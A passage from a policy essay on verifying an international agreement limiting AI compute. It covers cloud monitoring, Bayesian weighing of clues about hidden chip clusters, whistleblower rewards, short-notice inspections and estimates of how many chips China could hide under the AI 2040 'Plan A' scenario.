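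Critics of monitoring can reply that even metadata is sensitive. A sudden rise in a company's chip use could reveal to a rival that a new model is coming, and login records could show where its engineers work. Once a government has such a system, it can lower the thresholds or use the records for other purposes. For example, the 2024 draft gave generating misinformation as an example of malicious activity and let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models were capable of such activity. An official could have used that power against a model whose political output the government disliked.

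The danger depends a good deal on how the system is designed. Lu recommends limiting the kinds of information the government can request and the companies it can ask, and using technology that reports only whether a customer has complied. For example, a provider could keep the detailed records and report only customers who exceed 1.4 million H100-hours in a year. The authority would need a court's approval to see anything more, and the law would bar it from using the records for other purposes. Smaller customers would stay out of the government's files, but so would a developer who split a run among several small customers, unless the providers compared ownership records.

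## Combining the evidence and inspecting a suspected site

A steady electricity load, a row of cooling fans or a large cloud bill usually has an innocent explanation. An authority with several such clues about one site has to judge how likely an innocent explanation still is, and whether the remaining doubt justifies an inspection.

### From clues to a probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the clues:

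odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio of each clue

A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is to appear at a site hiding AI chips than at one that isn't.

Suppose three of the roughly 3,000 American sites that use more than 5 MW are hiding a cluster like the one in the worked example. Before looking at any evidence, the authority should give each site odds of about 1 to 1,000. It then finds a company that uses electricity day and night but has no obvious product (a likelihood ratio of 10), has more cooling equipment than its stated business needs (5) and has made large payments to a server reseller (20). The ratios are invented for illustration.

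1/1,000 × 10 × 5 × 20 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. The strongest clue alone would have given only 2%.

The starting odds matter as much as the clues. If the authority thinks there is only a 10% chance that any of the 3,000 sites is hiding a cluster, the odds for each site start at 1 to 30,000, and the same three clues raise the probability that the suspected site is hiding one to about 3%.

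Most likelihood ratios would be rough guesses. Parshall's meter screen has a ratio between 35 and 40, based on tests with real meter records, but nobody has measured how often innocent companies pay server resellers. If each of the three ratios is really half as large, the probability falls from 50% to 11%. The authority also has to count evidence that points to innocence, because an investigator who searches ten kinds of records and reports only the three that look suspicious will make almost any large company seem guilty.

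### Clues that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue does not make another more likely at the same kind of site. Electricity use and cooling are not independent, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. An ordinary data center with a steady load therefore has strong cooling too. An authority that already knows about the load learns little from the cooling, so the ratio for cooling might be 1.2 instead of 5, which would lower the probability to 19%.

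Ordinary data centers also buy servers, so the payments could have the same cause. In the worst case, the authority learns little more from the three clues together than from the strongest one alone. The table shows how many of the 3,000 sites the authority would have to visit to find all three hidden clusters, assuming each cluster produces all three clues.

| How the clues are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability for each flagged site | Sites to visit |
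|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1,000 | 50% | 6 |
| Load and cooling share a cause | 240 | 19% | About 16 |
| All three share a cause | 20 | 2% | About 150 |

Counting the innocent sites that would show every clue may be easier than estimating how closely the clues are related. If one site in 200 is an ordinary data center with all three clues, the combined ratio can't be higher than 200, which gives a probability of at most 17%. The authority needs evidence that distinguishes AI chips from other servers, such as serial numbers in a seller's records or an account from someone who has been inside, rather than more photographs of the fans.

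### Whistleblowers

A technician who installed the chips can tell an authority where they are, how many there are and who gives the orders. Scher and Thiergart group whistleblowers, spies, accidental leaks and interviews by international officials together, and judge that an authority could be using such sources within a year.

The more people know about a secret cluster, the more likely one of them is to report it. If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 39%. With 200 people it is 87%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but people on the same project may share the same loyalty or fear. This is probably partly why Rahman expects rewards to work well against private groups but poorly against states.

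The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would set up a program at BIS, the US export-control agency, to pay for tips about smuggled chips. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. In June it was pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It is not one of the three chip-export bills in the December text of the defense bill.

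PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summarizes the House version of the bill, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any collected fine of more than $1 million that results from their original information. A $50 million fine would therefore pay $5 million to $15 million. Non-US citizens could also claim. Employees could sue an employer who retaliated against them, and the government would have to provide a public website for tips and review them quickly.

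The reward could tempt a warehouse worker in Malaysia or an accountant at a front company. It would do less to expose companies with no assets the United States can seize, because it is paid from fines the government has collected. It also covers only export violations, so an engineer who reported an undeclared training run on chips that an American company had bought legally would get nothing. An authority with a domestic register would therefore need its own reward program.

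Rewards will also attract false tips, for example from competitors and dismissed employees. The authority should give more weight to details that it can check and that an outsider would be unlikely to know, such as serial numbers or the layout of a locked hall. Two tips from people who heard the same rumor should count as one.

### Payments and intelligence

At the price in the largest American smuggling case, 3,200 H100s in servers cost about $100 million. The buyer must also pay for electricity, cooling, rent and staff. Payments to a chip seller suggest who has the chips, and the same company's electricity and rent payments may show where they are. Bank records can also show that seemingly unrelated companies get their money from the same owner, which would help expose a training run split between several cloud customers.

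Investigators cannot always tell from the price of a purchase what was bought. The restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes were bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts and supplied through companies without the relevant credentials. An investigator looking only for large payments to known chip dealers would have missed them. A state can also pay for a secret cluster from a classified budget, in which case a foreign authority would probably have to rely on espionage.

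The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". An agency could use such methods before any treaty exists and keep using them if one collapsed. While a treaty was in force, it could compare the results with the other side's declarations. IFP also recommends prize competitions, government research programs and a fully verifiable data center, all of which would help mainly with sites whose owners cooperate.

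A state has more ways to hide a cluster than a company does. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A government could power a large cluster this way without using the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can completely rule out hidden sites, even ones with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site that large would be difficult to conceal. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a cluster intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

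Agencies also have to protect their sources, so they might give inspectors an address without saying how they got it. The inspectors then couldn't tell whether the tip was independent of their other evidence. For example, a satellite analyst may have looked at a building only because an informant mentioned it, and then read too much into an ordinary row of fans. It would be safer for the agency to tell inspectors which clues came from the same lead, even if it can't identify the lead.

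Secret evidence is useful for deciding where to look, but convincing a court or another government usually requires evidence that an authority can show them, which an inspection can provide.

### Short-notice inspections

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed nuclear weapons and eight at other sites. Each side chose the sites from a list that the other had declared, and announced its choice shortly before the visit. Eighteen visits would cover every flagged site in the first two rows of the table above, but only about an eighth of those in the third.

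New START is a better precedent for checking declared clusters than for finding hidden ones, because it gave inspectors no general right to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but no country used that right in the convention's first 25 years. A treaty on AI chips would need a similar right, and governments would have to be willing to use it. Inspections can also stop for unrelated reasons, as New START's did in March 2020 because of COVID-19. They never resumed. Tensions over Ukraine led to the treaty's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recounts.

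An authority can also choose sites at random. Parshall considers a developer who spreads a forbidden training run over 130 small sites in the United States, each with 16 chips. About 235,000 places could host one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site during a two-year run. The arithmetic is right if inspectors always detect the chips when they visit one of the sites, since about 5,400 visits over the two years would then be enough. But they would find only one or two sites in a typical year, and nearly all their visits would be to innocent businesses. Random inspections make sense for finding part of a network with many sites, but would be a poor way to find a single cluster.

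The authority should give hours of notice instead of weeks, and watch the exits from the moment it gives notice, because chips are easy to move. The 3,200 H100s fit in 400 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or roughly 50 tonnes in all, which a few trucks could take away. The power supply, cooling and cabling would take much longer to remove.

Inspectors would compare the building with what its owner has declared. Few of the things they might find would settle the matter alone.

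| What inspectors check | Suspicious finding | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips' identification numbers, read with the machines on | Chips missing from the register or registered elsewhere | Late paperwork after a sale |
| Power entering the building | Megawatts that the visible machines can't account for | Another tenant or an industrial process |
| Cooling, racks and cabling | Room for far more chips than are present | A planned expansion |
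| Stored files and job logs | An undeclared model, or missing logs | A downloaded public model, or routine deletion |
| Separate interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Poor memory or a confidentiality agreement |

How many inspections are enough depends partly on how much they need to deter. Parshall calls the choice of a detection goal largely political and gives a standard condition from the theory of inspections. A rational violator will go ahead only if

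chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

If the chance of being caught is 95%, a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain is enough to deter a violator. At 50% the penalty has to equal the gain, and at 10% it has to be nine times as large. Deterrence depends on the chance the violator perceives, so an authority benefits from publicizing its successes. This calculation is less helpful against a government that thinks secret AI could decide a war, because there may be no realistic penalty that matches such a gain.

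### An unclear finding or a refusal

An inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability that a site hides a cluster, but not to zero. If inspectors would find a hidden cluster 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. A careless inspection that would find only half of hidden clusters lowers it to 33%. Because dummy servers can fool inspectors, an authority should test its inspectors on staged sites to learn how often they find hidden clusters.

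Suppose the inspectors find 400 servers that aren't in the register, and the owner says they run weather simulations. The inspectors should first preserve the evidence by copying the logs, sealing unused equipment and, if the law allows, installing cameras. The owner then gets a few days to produce invoices, job records and the names of customers, which the authority can compare with records from the seller, the bank and the electricity company. If the records support the explanation, the owner has broken the registration rule but not a rule against training, and a fine is probably enough.

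While the authority is still unsure, it should prefer measures it can reverse. It could require a monitor on the power supply, visit again without notice, or stop further chip deliveries, as NVIDIA did with Megaspeed. Cutting off the power could do serious harm if the servers belong to a hospital or run other essential services, so the authority needs stronger evidence or a more urgent danger to justify it.

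Refusing an inspection is evidence too, but its strength depends on how often innocent owners refuse. If 80% of owners with a hidden cluster refuse and only 20% of innocent ones do, the likelihood ratio is 4. A refusal would then raise the probability of a hidden cluster from 50% to 80%, or from 19% to 49%. At military sites, where perhaps 60% of innocent owners would refuse, the ratio is only 1.3.

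The authority can make a refusal more informative by offering a visit that protects the owner's secrets. Inspectors could agree to cover screens, leave their own electronics outside and look only at the power supply and the chips' identification numbers. An owner with only ordinary secrets to protect should accept these terms, so one who still refuses looks more suspicious.

An American regulator could also ask a court for a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. They can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan, even if they have no specific evidence against it. By analogy, a regulator could probably get warrants for random inspections as well as for visits to suspected sites.

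If a government refuses an inspection, other governments may have no court to turn to. A treaty can make refusal itself a violation and set out the response, such as an emergency meeting within days and then a halt to chip sales. Without agreed steps, a country that suspects cheating may have to choose between doing nothing and abandoning the treaty.

### How many chips China could hide

A supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed public estimate of hidden compute under such a treaty. In the scenario's Plan A, the United States and China agree to take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing chips to data centers that both can audit. The supplement considers a case in which the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the agreement takes effect.

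The figures cited from the project measure different things. The last column compares them with a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's scenario figure for the start of 2029.

| Estimate | What it describes | In a stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | Existing chips that the two countries could track down | 3 million remain untraced |
| 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) | Share of the world's AI compute that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
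| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Median hidden stock, before allowing for later detection | 0.75% |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | Stock assumed in the story's branch about a secret Chinese project | 0.25% |

The 98.5% figure comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the plan. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's range, so it looks like a cautious rounding rather than a central estimate. It is also easy to confuse with the 1.5 million chips, which are only half as many chips as the 1.5% represents.

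The supplement gives its range for the hidden stock as a share of the world's compute, so it does not support Astral Codex Ten's further claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If China had the same share when the agreement began, the median hidden stock would be about 8% of its compute, and the top of the range about 15%.

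The estimated share is low because most AI chips are in very large data centers, which are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, estimate that about 99% are in large data centers that owners could declare. Investigators would trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Auditors at the factories would watch where new chips went, so a secret project would depend mainly on chips it had diverted before the agreement.

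The length of the head start therefore matters a lot. Growth from 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the start of 2029 means the world's stock of computing power slightly more than doubles each year, so over half of it at any time is less than a year old. A government that begins a year ahead can divert chips from that newer half as they leave the factory, before anyone is watching closely, while one that begins a month ahead has to remove most of its chips from places where sellers and customers already know about them.

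The estimate also assumes that both governments are competent, and it depends on the size of the world's chip stock. The same 0.75% would have been about 165,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Waiting several years to make an agreement could therefore leave many more chips hidden, even if investigators traced the same share.

### Checking the estimate against today's records

Today's records are not good enough to trace 98.5% of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced. That is 5% of the total, more than three times the 1.5% that would remain if 98.5% were traced. They use the million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which would be that large only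 if nearly all the untraced chips were in one place.

Past smuggling also exceeds the supplement's range. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is 3% of the world's stock at the time, and even the bottom of Epoch's interval is 1.3%. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, since Chinese dealers trade them quite openly. The supplement's estimate also relies heavily on the assumption that the United States carries out Plan A's policies well, which would mean much better tracking than it had in those years.

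The estimate covers chips that China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might already have strong suspicions. For example, they might see a 50% chance that a site hides a cluster, and an inspection might resolve the doubt. The median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents does not account for anything that investigators discover later.

A stock of that size would be hard to hide in one place because it would need about 2.2 gigawatts of power with H100 servers, or 0.7 gigawatts with the hardware that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. If China instead split it into sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reveal, it would need 150 sites. Each would have its own staff, suppliers and power supply, any of which could reveal it.

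A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100s would be large by today's standards. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, it could do about nine times as much computation in 90 days as the largest known training run used. The case for tolerating such a stock depends on it being small compared with what everyone else would have by then.

### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that a secret project would be slow enough for the plan to work. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that such a project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why it would take so long when, in the same scenario, open competition would produce superintelligence about a year after the pause begins. The plan would also make new AI research public, so the secret project could use everyone else's ideas.

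The project replies that progress depends heavily on compute. In the story, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while everyone else has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The plan also tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms and lets open projects advance mainly by adding chips, because ideas can leak to a secret project but chips are easier to control. This answer is reasonable if nobody finds a much more efficient way to train AI. Another commenter thinks somebody probably will, and the project acknowledges that it is uncertain how much algorithmic progress would leak.

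Other critics think the estimate understates the risks of a secret project for the cheater. One commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70%. Under Parshall's condition, a penalty of less than half the gain would then deter it. The same commenter noted that most AI chips may break after about five years of use, which would cripple a project that couldn't get new ones. Another pointed out that the chance of a leak grows as staff and leaders change and intelligence agencies have more time to search. These points are plausible, but the 70% is one person's guess, and lightly used chips could last longer.

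The project agrees that investigators would very likely find a secret cluster of this size, though it is less sure of this than of its case for the late 2030s. In its scenario, both countries are confident by 2040 that no secret project exists because they have better technology, including reliable lie detectors. In another reply, the project put the chance of such lie detectors in that scenario at about two-thirds and said that the plan's merits don't depend on them. Confidence that nobody is cheating seems to depend on them more than that reply suggests. The project has also said that its team disagreed about secret projects while writing the scenario, that it remains quite uncertain, and that more research could improve the estimate considerably.

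Under Plan A, each country would keep many of its newest chips where the other could destroy them in response to a violation. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this may not work if detection takes several days, because in that time AI systems that improve themselves could make enormous progress, or the violator could copy its models elsewhere. This objection applies mostly to violations at large declared sites, where only automatic monitoring could respond quickly enough. If a secret cluster needs years to catch up, an inspection that takes a week to arrange would usually still be in time.

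Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the agreement could not work without trust. Each country would have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the standards of evidence, and believe that the inspections weren't a cover for spying. Independent intelligence and chip sales records reduce the need to trust the declarations, but the rest of the objection holds. For example, two governments can agree on how many megawatts a building uses but disagree about whether that proves anything.

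*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions. The project replied that it had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thinks even a loosely structured agreement would be much better than none. That may be true of the agreement as a whole, but the lack of a procedure would do the most damage when one country suspects the other of cheating. Before either has a particular building in mind, the two countries could much more easily agree on how much evidence entitles one of them to an inspection, how soon it must take place and who judges the result.
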